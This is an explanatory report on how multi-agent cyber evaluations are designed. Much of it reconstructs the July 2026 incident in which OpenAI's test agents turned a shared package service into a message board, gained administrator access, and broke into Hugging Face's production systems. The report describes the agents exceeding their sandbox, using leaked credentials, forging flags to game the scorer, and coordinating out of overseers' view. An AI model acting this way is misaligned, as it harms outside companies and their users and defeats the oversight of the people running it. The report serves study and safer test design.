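# Cyber evaluations in which many AI agents share a service and attack an outside system

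## What is a multi-agent cyber evaluation with a shared service?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. Roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a research organisation that OpenAI invited to study the agents' records.

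A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers run such tests before releasing a model, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. A multi-agent cyber evaluation with a shared service runs many agents at once and connects them to the same internal system, so that what one agent does there can affect another. Some experimenters build that connection on purpose, but in July it was a by-product of ordinary infrastructure.

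### The parts of a test

In this field, an agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools over many steps to do an assigned task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the steps as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. Software called a harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command, and feeds the results back to the model. A developer can start thousands of agents from one model, each with its own task and record of what it has done. The study uses words like "plan" to describe a pattern of output, without implying human-like understanding or intent.

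Much cyber testing uses "capture-the-flag" tasks. In a made-up example, a developer gives an agent the source code of a file converter, a description of a bug in it, and an input that makes it crash. A second machine runs the same converter and holds a secret string that ordinary users of the converter can't read. The agent has to work out how to use the crash to break into that machine and return the string. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the collection of 898 tasks that OpenAI was running in July, follows this pattern with real bugs in real software.

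The secret string is called the flag. Crashing the converter does not count as a pass, whereas an agent that holds the flag has, in principle, run its own code with privileges it should not have had. The scorer is the program that decides whether the agent has passed. The simplest scorer compares two strings, but Wang and colleagues also have another AI agent read the record of the run to check that the attack used the given bug. The budget is the amount of computation or time an agent may use before its run ends. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task in their main experiments, whereas some of OpenAI's agents in July could run for days. If the bug in the converter cannot be used to get the flag, the task is impossible, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

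The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. The machine with the flag is an external target because it is outside the sandbox, but the developer has simulated it for the test. Hugging Face was also an external target, but it was real and wasn't part of any assigned task.

The shared service supplies software that the agents need. An agent trying to exploit a file converter may well need a compiler or a library, but a sandbox without internet access cannot fetch either from the public sites where programmers get them. So the developer keeps an internal copy of those sites and lets every sandbox use it. OpenAI used a commercial product called Artifactory, and explained in its technical report on the incident that this let agents install what they needed with less direct contact with the outside and fewer breakdowns. This is a sensible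 security measure, but a service that stores things for many users also lets one user leave something for another to find. METR points out that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so the agents could see traces of one another's package requests before any of them had written a message. They later used the service as a message board by leaving notes and files there.

Several agents form an agent group once their actions can affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, similarly defines a system as multi-agent when at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The agents can all be copies of a single model, but however many copies there are, they form a group only if they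 can affect one another, for example by writing to a common store.

### Teams, accidental neighbours and planted messages

Experimenters can put agents in contact in three quite different ways, and the results answer different questions.

Evaluators can build a planned team by telling the agents to cooperate and giving them the means to do so. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an example outside cybersecurity, in which a lead agent plans the research and then creates subagents that search for information in parallel. OpenAI trains its leading models with a collaboration tool that lets an agent launch a few subagents and exchange information with them. In a cyber test, a lead agent might send one helper to study the converter's memory handling and another to look for a second bug. Such a test can show how much a group achieves when cooperation is allowed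 and expected, but not whether agents would look for partners on their own, because they were told to cooperate.

Teamwork is also harder in hacking than in research. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, notes that in several well-known systems the parallel copies either all attempt the same problem or take separate subtasks without side effects on a shared environment. But when agents attack the same live target, one can crash a program that another is halfway through exploiting, so the team has to spend some effort avoiding such conflicts.

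The agents may instead have separate tasks and share only a service, with no instruction to cooperate. Evaluators can then observe whether the agents notice one another and what they do next. The July case is the largest documented instance, and it was an accident. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post, describes a small one that Anthropic built deliberately in August 2026. Three virtual machines each ran an identical copy of Claude, a fourth ran the server that all three copies worked on, and the copies' tasks contradicted one another.

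This arrangement comes closest to what might happen in practice, but its independent observations are hard to count. An agent that joins an attack after reading that hundreds of others have joined does not choose independently. Seven hundred participants in one connected group are therefore statistically closer to one observation than to seven hundred. To estimate how often such a group attacks an outside target, an experimenter would have to wipe the service and rerun the whole group many times, which would be expensive.

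Planted messages avoid this problem. The experimenter runs one test agent with access to a channel and fills the channel with notes that appear to come from other agents. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* to reproduce parts of the July incident with publicly available models. Their script added notes to a mock package store while the test agent worked, and they ran each step of the incident 64 times. Every run starts from the same state and none can influence the next, so the experimenter can measure how often a model given these messages asks for help or passes on an exploit.

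Slocum and colleagues say that theirs is not a true multi-agent setup. No other agent improves on the test agent's reply or recruits it for something larger. Because the experimenters wrote the messages themselves, they also learn nothing about how often real agents would write them. Slocum and colleagues found that the rate at which agents asked for help depended strongly on the notes already in the store, and they did not know what notes the OpenAI agents had seen. They say this is where their reproduction most likely differs from the original.

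### Why the safeguards come off

Developers put filters called cyber classifiers around their released models to detect and block dangerous hacking activity. They often switch these classifiers off in capability tests. OpenAI, for example, runs ExploitGym without them to estimate a model's maximum hacking ability, so that it can design safeguards to match. A score obtained with the classifiers on mostly measures the classifiers, so it would be of little use for working out how strong they have to be.

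Wang and colleagues measured this difference. With OpenAI's filters disabled under a programme for approved security researchers, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks. With the default filters back on, the agent was stopped before it had used any tools in 88.2 per cent of cases. In the rest, it was stopped after about four requests on average, while it was still surveying the target and had made no progress towards an exploit. Anyone who saw only the filtered result would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 could not do this kind of work.

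Models learn during training to decline some requests, and switching off the filter does not undo that training. With the filters disabled, GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1, a model from a Chinese developer, refused 23 times.

A model's filters can block researchers who don't have special access. They stopped Slocum and colleagues from running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, on the last two steps of their reproduction.

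Testing with the classifiers off removes one layer of protection for outsiders. METR did not test whether the classifiers would have stopped the July attack, but thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the actions in it. Without the classifiers, safety depends much more on the sandbox and on whatever it is connected to. The more faithfully a test measures dangerous ability, the more the developer depends on containment, and I doubt any test design removes that tension entirely.

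### What one agent's score can miss

Even if a developer does all this properly, the number of tasks one isolated agent can solve may understate what many agents could do, for reasons that have little to do with how clever each agent is.

A group of agents can solve more tasks than a single agent even without communicating. In the ExploitGym experiments, the strongest combination of model and harness solved 157 tasks within two hours. Across all models, including some runs of up to six hours, agents working separately solved 239. Part of that gain comes from variety, since different models solved different tasks, and part from the longer runs. Many copies of one model would bring less variety.

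Communication also lets an agent start from what another has already found. Notes on a message board remain available after the agent that wrote them has used up its budget, so the group's work can continue past the limit on a single run. Agents can also run experiments that would make no sense for an agent working alone. Some of the agents in July risked ruining their own task to produce information for the rest. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

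This is a judgement, though, and METR qualifies it. METR says it is hard to know how difficult those milestones were without further experiments, and that the agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the scorer, during the period it examined. There is also no comparison with agents that could not interact. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effect: inherited effects, which would appear even if the agents could not interact; amplified effects, which interaction makes more likely or more damaging; and effects that arise only through combination. In the file-converter example, the effect is inherited if one agent would have broken in anyway. It is amplified if isolated agents break in occasionally and connected ones do so often. It arises only through combination if two agents each hold half of the exploit and neither could have found both halves.

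The experimenter can tell these apart by running the same agents twice, with the same tasks and total budget, and dividing the service in one run so that no agent can see another's traces. An effect that remains when the service is divided does not come from interaction between the agents. This method doesn't work for effects such as collusion, which by definition require a relation between agents, so the experimenter has to compare groups that keep that relation. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations and benchmarks and list isolating interaction effects as one of the open problems.

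### Capability and propensity

An evaluation can measure agents' capability, meaning what they can do, or their propensity, meaning what they tend to do unasked. To measure capability, an experimenter tells the agent to attack, removes obstacles unrelated to skill, and sees how far it gets. To measure propensity, the experimenter gives the agent some other task, leaves a forbidden route within its reach, and counts how often the agent takes it.

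A single run can mix capability with inclination. A refusal looks like a failure in the results table, although the agent may have been able to do the task. An agent that stays inside its sandbox may have had no inclination to leave, or may have tried to leave and failed, and the score does not distinguish the two. OpenAI began the July runs as a capability test, to find out whether its models could exploit particular bugs. According to METR, the agents were instructed to use only the specified bug and told that any other approach would fail. Breaking into the assigned target would have shown only capability, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, which also showed a readiness to go well outside the task.

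When agents work in a group, it is harder to define what counts as acting unasked. Agents that reached the message board found requests and assignments from other agents there, and METR allows that they may have taken these for instructions. A tendency to start an attack is different from a tendency to go along with one, and the two probably call for different remedies. Planted messages can help distinguish them, since an experimenter can run the same agent with a request in the channel, with only some information there, or with nothing.

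After the incident, OpenAI built a separate test of propensity, meaning how readily a model compromises systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall to less than one per cent of its starting level when the agents ran with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, the company's programming product, instead of the sparse instructions it uses for research models. OpenAI reported this figure itself and has an obvious interest in it. If the figure holds up, a propensity score describes a model together with its instructions and harness, rather than the model alone.

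## How is such a test built?

OpenAI ran the same 898 ExploitGym tasks as Wang and colleagues, but with different agent budgets, ways of getting software and scorers. Those differences changed what an agent could do and what a pass meant, so a score from one version cannot replace a score from the other.

### The tasks

The software's maintainers have since fixed every bug in ExploitGym. The agent receives the source code, a description of the bug, the input that triggers it, the compiled program and the instructions for building it. Wang and colleagues can also include the patch, which would show the agent where the fault was, but they leave it out by default to keep the task realistic.

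Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Another 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the kernel of the Linux operating system. The models' results differed most sharply on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Claude Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

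The designer can change the difficulty by switching standard defences on or off. One of these loads a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison with such defences off. When they reran the solved tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The scores in the main comparison therefore come from attacks on software that is easier to break than a normal, up-to-date installation.

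Some tasks have no solution. Automated tools found many of the bugs by feeding programs malformed input until they crashed. A crash proves that a program has a fault, but not that an attacker can use it to take control. Some of the kernel bugs came with working exploits, but for many tasks nobody has a working exploit to check against. In July, one agent concluded that its bug was useless because the program discarded the affected output before anything else could read it.

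The paper doesn't say how many tasks are impossible through the assigned bug, but METR reports that the paper's authors estimate the share at roughly 30 to 40 per cent, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI reports that, before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22 per cent. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so an impossible task could still count as solved if an agent got the flag some other way. The authors' estimate may also be too high, and a stronger model may yet solve some of the 198.

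### Agents and budgets

Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own container, a walled-off portion of a computer, with four processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. Each agent had one attempt at its task, with a two-hour limit. The limit affected some models much more than others. In a longer trial, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past two hours, and its progress had not clearly levelled off at six.

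OpenAI's runs were much larger. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models in the experiments that began on 7 July. It gave them a range of reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its products allow.

In a group, the budget also determines how long agents overlap. An agent that stops after two hours may never see a reply to its question, but one that runs for days can wait for the reply and act on it. If budgets differ, an agent that has nearly used up its own can hand its notes to one with plenty left. A designer who sets budgets to study a single agent's persistence may therefore make cooperation easier without meaning to.

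### The shared service

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. It could let a workload read internet pages through a filtered cache or give it no browsing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access and got their software from Artifactory. Wang and colleagues instead used a proxy that let their agents reach a short list of approved public sites for packages and building tools, and blocked everything else.

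A package repository like OpenAI's typically downloads a file from the internet the first time someone requests it, then keeps a copy for later users. This requires both internet access and shared storage, so the agents could leave notes in the repository and possibly reach the internet through it.

Shared credentials made this worse. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory login, which agents used in May to leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. On 5 and 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI removed that login from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. Agents in the next round of tests could still leave short messages in the names of stored folders, which METR says took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

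OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated in most of its training and evaluation, and turns on its collaboration features in only a fraction of cases (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

### The external target

In ExploitGym, the program under attack runs in a separate container or virtual machine. The agent can send it input any number of times and can ask a controller to restore it to a clean state, so a failed attempt that crashes the program does not end the test.

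The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a larger closed target called "The Last Ones". It is a simulated network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The experimenter owns every machine that the attack is supposed to touch, but the target is closed only if the agents cannot reach anything else. The long chain of steps also lets the experimenter see partial progress, whereas an ExploitGym run that completes most of the work needed to reach the flag scores the same as one that makes no progress. In a group test, the experimenter could see whether one agent continued from the step where another stopped.

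### The scorer and the logs

Wang and colleagues use AI judges to check whether an agent reached the flag through the assigned bug, and this check lowers the scores considerably. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but earned only 120 passes, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and earned 157 passes. In the other cases, the agents got in through a different weakness, often an easier one close to the assigned bug.

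To check the judges, two experts labelled a sample of successful runs by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58 usable cases. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56 and wrongly accepted an unrelated bug in the other two. This agreement is good, but the sample is small and comes from agents that had no evident reason to deceive the judge. Runs in which an agent doctors its own record would be harder to judge.

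OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the test worked only if the flag stayed secret. In July the agents worked out from published code how the flags were generated, and could then produce them without attacking the target. OpenAI says most of the agents already had the right flag by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. To prevent forgery, a designer can generate flags from a secret that is not in the published code.

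A transcript of an agent's reasoning and actions may be enough when the agent works alone. A group test also needs a record of the shared service that shows who wrote each message, who read it and when, because a message can only influence an agent that has read it. METR received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, but the transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them to determine which agent had acted first.

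### What the designer has to decide

Yang and colleagues list eight features that can vary between multi-agent systems, including who can reach whom, where information is stored, who holds authority and who can observe the whole system. They warn that these features often change together. For instance, replacing private package stores with a shared one lets agents communicate, but may also let them find credentials other agents left behind. If attacks then increased, an experimenter would not know which of the two was responsible. Yang and colleagues advise changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting the others that change with it.

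Read access is hard to separate from write access. An experimenter might want agents to see one another's traces without being able to reply, but a cache stores something whenever an agent requests a new file, so a request can serve as a message. A read-only condition therefore needs a fixed copy of the repository that no request can alter.

If the experimenter does not wipe the service between runs, the second run starts with the first run's discoveries. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Even wiping the service does not always give a clean start. The internal research model behind most of the July activity had been trained while an unintended message board was available, and deleting files would not remove what it had learned there.

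Giving each agent its own login lets the experimenter trace a message to its author. The designer has to decide separately whether the other agents see verified names, unverified names, or no names. Each choice tests something different about trust. On the July board, any agent could post under any name.

If all the agents have the same task, one solution works for all of them, and the group may do little more than copy it. If the tasks differ, agents gain from cooperating only if they find something generally useful, such as a way to fool the scorer. In the July runs, the agents had many different tasks, but some found others with exactly the same task and formed teams.

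The mix of solvable and impossible tasks also affects scoring. Wang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stop early after judging that a bug could not be exploited. The models may sometimes have been right, but correctly reporting that a task is impossible scores zero, the same as failing. A designer who knows which tasks are impossible can give credit for stopping. OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of graders that do this.

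A simulated target can start every run in the same state, so runs can be compared fairly. A live target would show whether an attack works against real defenders, but attacking it would cause harm. Its owners would also patch it, revoke passwords and lock intruders out, so the second group to attack it would face a different system from the first.

### A worked illustration with four conditions

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a shared channel makes agents more likely to attack a decoy, a simulated server that isn't part of their assignment. The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented.

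The experimenter forms 40 groups of 20 agents and allows each group 40 hours of agent time in total. Chance decides which ten groups go into each of four conditions. In two of the conditions the members of a group share one package repository. In the other two, every agent has a private repository with the same software in it, so that it can install what it needs but cannot see anyone else. Half the groups receive tasks for which a working exploit is known. The other half receive the same tasks with the flag removed from the target, which makes them impossible by any route. (An agent that breaks in and finds nothing is not in quite the same position as one whose bug is useless, but at least the experimenter can be sure that the task is impossible.)

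The table gives the average share of agents in a group that attack the decoy.

| | Private repositories | Shared repository |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | 2% | 4% |
| Impossible tasks | 10% | 45% |

Comparing cells across a row shows the effect of communication, because the tasks are the same and only the contact between agents differs. The effect is 2 percentage points for solvable tasks and 35 for impossible ones. Comparing cells down the left-hand column shows that impossible tasks add 8 points when agents are alone. The difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells is 43 points, but it combines the two causes, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The July incident provides observations only for the right-hand column, since all the agents could reach the same repository.

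To keep budgets equal, the computation used to read and write messages has to come out of each group's 40 hours. Otherwise, the connected groups will have more computation than the others. Agents with solvable tasks may also finish early, leaving them less time to stray. This affects comparisons down a column more than comparisons across a row, but the experimenter should report attacks per hour of running time as well as the totals.

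The choice of measure can hide the effect of connecting the agents. Suppose the experimenter counted the groups in which at least one agent attacked the decoy. If each isolated agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The isolated groups would then look almost as dangerous as the connected ones, even though a typical isolated group contains two attackers and a typical connected group contains nine.

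Researchers have to randomly assign whole groups to work with or without the channel, because an agent's behaviour in a connected group depends on what the others do. If ten agents in a group could use the channel and ten could not, the ten without it might still be affected by it, for example when they use a repository that the others had overloaded or altered. They would then no longer show how agents behave without the channel.

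The analysis has to treat the group as the unit as well, since connected agents are not independent observations. A standard formula gives the effective number of observations:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Each condition has N = 200 agents in groups of m = 20. If ρ, the correlation between members of the same group, is 0, the agents count as 200 independent observations. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 19, and if every group acts as one, they count as ten. Adding agents to existing groups barely helps, so the money is better spent on more groups.

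If the channel makes no difference and each side of the comparison has one group, the connected group still has an even chance of producing the higher figure. With three groups on each side, the chance that all three connected groups produce higher figures than the other three is 1 in 20. With ten on each side, the equivalent result is very unlikely to happen by luck.

### What existing benchmarks measure

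Evaluations of multi-agent security cover systems ranging from agents that debate or vote to teams under a lead agent. Yang and colleagues write that a malicious instruction in such a system may stay with the agent that received it, spread to others, remain in shared memory, influence a collective decision or reach an agent with the power to carry it out.

The survey's audit of 44 evaluation and benchmark works found three problems besides the difficulty of isolating interaction effects. First, benchmarks lack comparable measures that help locate the cause of a failure. The choice of measure can matter even for single agents. In ExploitGym, the same GPT-5.5 runs score 120 or 210 depending on whether the route to the flag counts. Second, benchmarks are hard to reuse on systems with different designs. Third, they have trouble representing open systems, in which participants come and go.

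That last gap matters for cases like the one in July. Yang and colleagues observe that many tests fix the participants, their connections and the attacker's powers for the whole run. On the July board, new batches of agents arrived while others were ending, and some gained administrator rights during the run. The survey also traces each attack back to an adversary who controls something at the start, such as a document, a user account or one of the agents, but nobody had planted a malicious agent or message in OpenAI's system. A benchmark that measures only how well a group resists an intruder could give that group a good score without testing what it would do when there is no intruder.

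## What happened in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation?

Agents in training began leaving messages in OpenAI's package service in May 2026, before the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did the same. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and erased the earlier messages, but within three days other agents had started a new message board.

Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from three organisations, and each saw a different part of them. OpenAI had the records of its own systems, and its account is the source for most of what is known about events before July. METR read the agents' messages and reasoning from 7 to 13 July, but it saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs, including some that the agents had left on another company's machines.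 All times here are in UTC.

### Notes in the package service, May to July

OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, but its account of the notes begins with a training run on 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but it happened to leave a file in the service.

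On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a file from a protein database it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. On 13 May, more than six weeks before the July attack, an agent searched Hugging Face for the missing protein file. It used a user's access token, which works like a password and was already exposed in public. On 26 May, agents in another workload used more of these tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July attack.

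On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks exploited a flaw in Artifactory's login system and gained administrator rights. METR read the transcript of the first agent believed to have done this. In it, the agent discovers a message board that agents with other tasks were already using. OpenAI says that over the next eight days, agents ran their own commands inside the service and shared credentials and results through the board. OpenAI's responders traced some suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

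The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While investigating the outage the next day, OpenAI found signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service and took it offline. A rebuilt instance came online early on 6 July. METR reports that OpenAI said the replacement erased every message on the old board.

### The new board

OpenAI allowed its cyber tests to restart on 7 July, and the earliest run in METR's records began at about 21:00. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a software project's public bug-tracking page, which OpenAI treats as the first successful outside contact after the rebuild. This was about 16 hours before the first trace of the new board, so the agents did not need that board to get onto the internet. They used a different weakness in Artifactory, which OpenAI had not known about when it rebuilt the service.

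OpenAI and METR give different times for the start of the new board. OpenAI puts the first write to it at 16:01 on 8 July. METR says that an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 established it at about 23:00. This was the agent from the previous section whose assigned bug turned out to be useless. METR also says that the agent had discovered how to create folders in the service seven hours before it posted its first message, and had made several as tests. That would have been at about 16:00. OpenAI is probably counting from the first folder, and METR from the first message.

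By 17:00 on 8 July, some agents were already exchanging messages on an earlier board, which used another feature of Artifactory. PHASEONE10841 did not know about this board, so at least two groups of agents came up with the idea separately that day. The later board soon had far more users.

The first message on the board was a request for ideas about the useless bug. Not counting files, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages after three hours, and 76 agents had posted 1,953 after six. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, roughly 6,000 of which were files. The board grew partly because agents told each other about it, and partly because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July and many of those agents joined.

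Most of the agents in the tests never used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Assuming that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 participants were at most 6 per cent of the total and the 700 attackers at most 3.5 per cent. We can't infer from these percentages how many agents would have joined if they had found the board, because some may have solved their task or used up their budget before they had a reason to search Artifactory. According to METR, the agents that did search it had usually received an impossible task.

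### The models involved

METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. METR cannot rule out a small contribution from other models.

The internal research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that the model's training included persistence and collaboration with other agents, and that only a small number of its staff used it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release the model. In an update a week later, OpenAI described it as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

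The 95 per cent does not show how much more willing the internal research model was to attack, because it could also reflect how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, how many of them had impossible tasks and how long each could run. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for traces of the board, 122, or about 10 per cent, came from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have been less common among the attackers than among the board's users, but the two percentages come from different counts and the gap is small.

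GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the board and also attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that one repeated an attack developed by the internal research model, running code on another Hugging Face machine. It then tried and failed to extend its access. Others used credentials from Hugging Face's systems to read small amounts of private data. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to the internal research model.

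### From exposed credentials to production systems

The agents broke into another outside system before Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, they entered a program that a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, had put online. The program ran tests from CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks that overlaps with ExploitGym. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. From inside the customer's program, they could use the internet much more freely than through Artifactory, and they later used the program as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

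The agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. OpenAI counted four such accounts, each on a different service, as part of the incident. The agents used one to relay traffic and stage material, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

The search for a way into Hugging Face began that same morning. At about 08:00, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset there that it thought might help with its task, but the owner had to approve each request for access. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

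An agent called 38148c found credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and posted them for the other agents. METR reports two working credentials. OpenAI reports 14, which the agent had found in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. The two accounts give the same time almost to the minute, so they describe the same discovery and differ only in the count.

For the rest of the day, the agents did not get far into the site. They tried to open their own accounts, apparently without success. They also asked the owners of restricted datasets for access, and a few of these requests succeeded. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server.

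The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service, early on Saturday 11 July. At about 04:40, 38148c exploited a weakness in how the site processed uploaded datasets and got a Hugging Face server to return some of its own confidential files. The files contained credentials for the production systems, which were on the board less than half an hour later.

This weakness let the agents read files but not run commands. At 16:07, an agent used a second weakness in the same part of the site to run its own command on a Hugging Face server. That evening, agents extended this access to more servers and set up a way to keep sending those servers instructions. Around midnight, one agent got what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, a group of machines that together run a company's programs. By early morning, agents had also started programs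 with high privileges in other clusters. According to OpenAI, less than 13 hours had passed since the first command.

METR tracked the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 per cent of them were taking part in it when the first weakness was confirmed, and the share then rose quickly to over 90 per cent. METR thinks agents joined mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. It notes that some may have helped only briefly before moving on.

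The 533 were the board's established users at the time, which is why their participation rate is much higher than the rate for all its users. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July joined the attack, a little under 60 per cent. At least 167 of the attackers must have come from outside the 533, and METR found that agents reaching the board during the attack joined in very quickly. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

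### The sudden end of many runs

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important organisers, stopped running at the same moment. METR identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped by early that morning.

METR does not know why the runs ended. The agents came from at least two batches with different starting times, and METR found no discussion on the board of many budgets running out together. It therefore thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, although it did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for the stoppage.

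Evidence from outside OpenAI fits METR's timing. The agents stored tools and captured files in public Hugging Face repositories, and a security company's monitoring detected two of these repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* dates the uploads there from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July, so they ended within minutes of the time METR reconstructed. Only part of that day's activity passed through these two repositories, so the end of the uploads does not show that all activity stopped.

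The attack went on for more than a day. Messages about Hugging Face became much less frequent after most of the agents stopped, and METR describes the attack as winding down, but OpenAI's table places some of the most serious losses after that point. On the afternoon of 12 July, agents collected database credentials and many other keys from servers in four regions. They also downloaded a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes from a user's account. At 22:59 they connected the Modal customer's program to Hugging Face's internal company network, and at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after most of the agents had stopped, they downloaded private source code. The remaining agents could still use the credentials and access that the larger group had obtained.

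Also on 13 July, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and proposed including the change in the company's software. The proposal was closed without being adopted, so the change never reached the live service.

Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day and contacted Modal to close off the agents' base there. METR found that some agents noticed their credentials had stopped working. One took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

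OpenAI's report dates the compromise from 11 to 13 July, but Hugging Face's reconstruction of the campaign covers a longer period. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The difference mostly reflects what each company includes. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, begins while the agents are still confined to a third party's system. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its own infrastructure, roughly the time between the first file disclosure on 11 July and the last recorded action.

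Hugging Face's record starts six hours before OpenAI says the agents first ran code in the Modal customer's program. The earlier actions may have been failed attempts or simple requests, but the published times alone are not enough to confirm this.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that prepare datasets for display on the site. They took full control of at least one of the underlying machines, obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system.

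The phrase "administrator-equivalent access" sounds broader than what OpenAI describes in detail, which is read-only access that let the agent list what was running in that cluster. The summary's "one cluster" is correct for that kind of access, but it does not cover the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI separately reports that agents created privileged programs in other connected clusters, so they could change things there as well as look. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, had already said that the intruder moved into several internal clusters.

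At that stage, Hugging Face said the intrusion had affected a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. OpenAI's later report is consistent with this, since the repository the agents altered was private and nobody adopted the change.

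Hugging Face later concluded that some customer content had been reached. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, a news report on the company's findings, that the only such content was ExploitGym solutions stored in five datasets. OpenAI mentions two private CyberGym files, rows from private datasets and ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. Some or all of these may belong to the five datasets, since CyberGym and ExploitGym share many tasks, but the two descriptions do not match item by item. The known customer losses seem to have been mainly test material, but "ExploitGym solutions" may not be a complete list.

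### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

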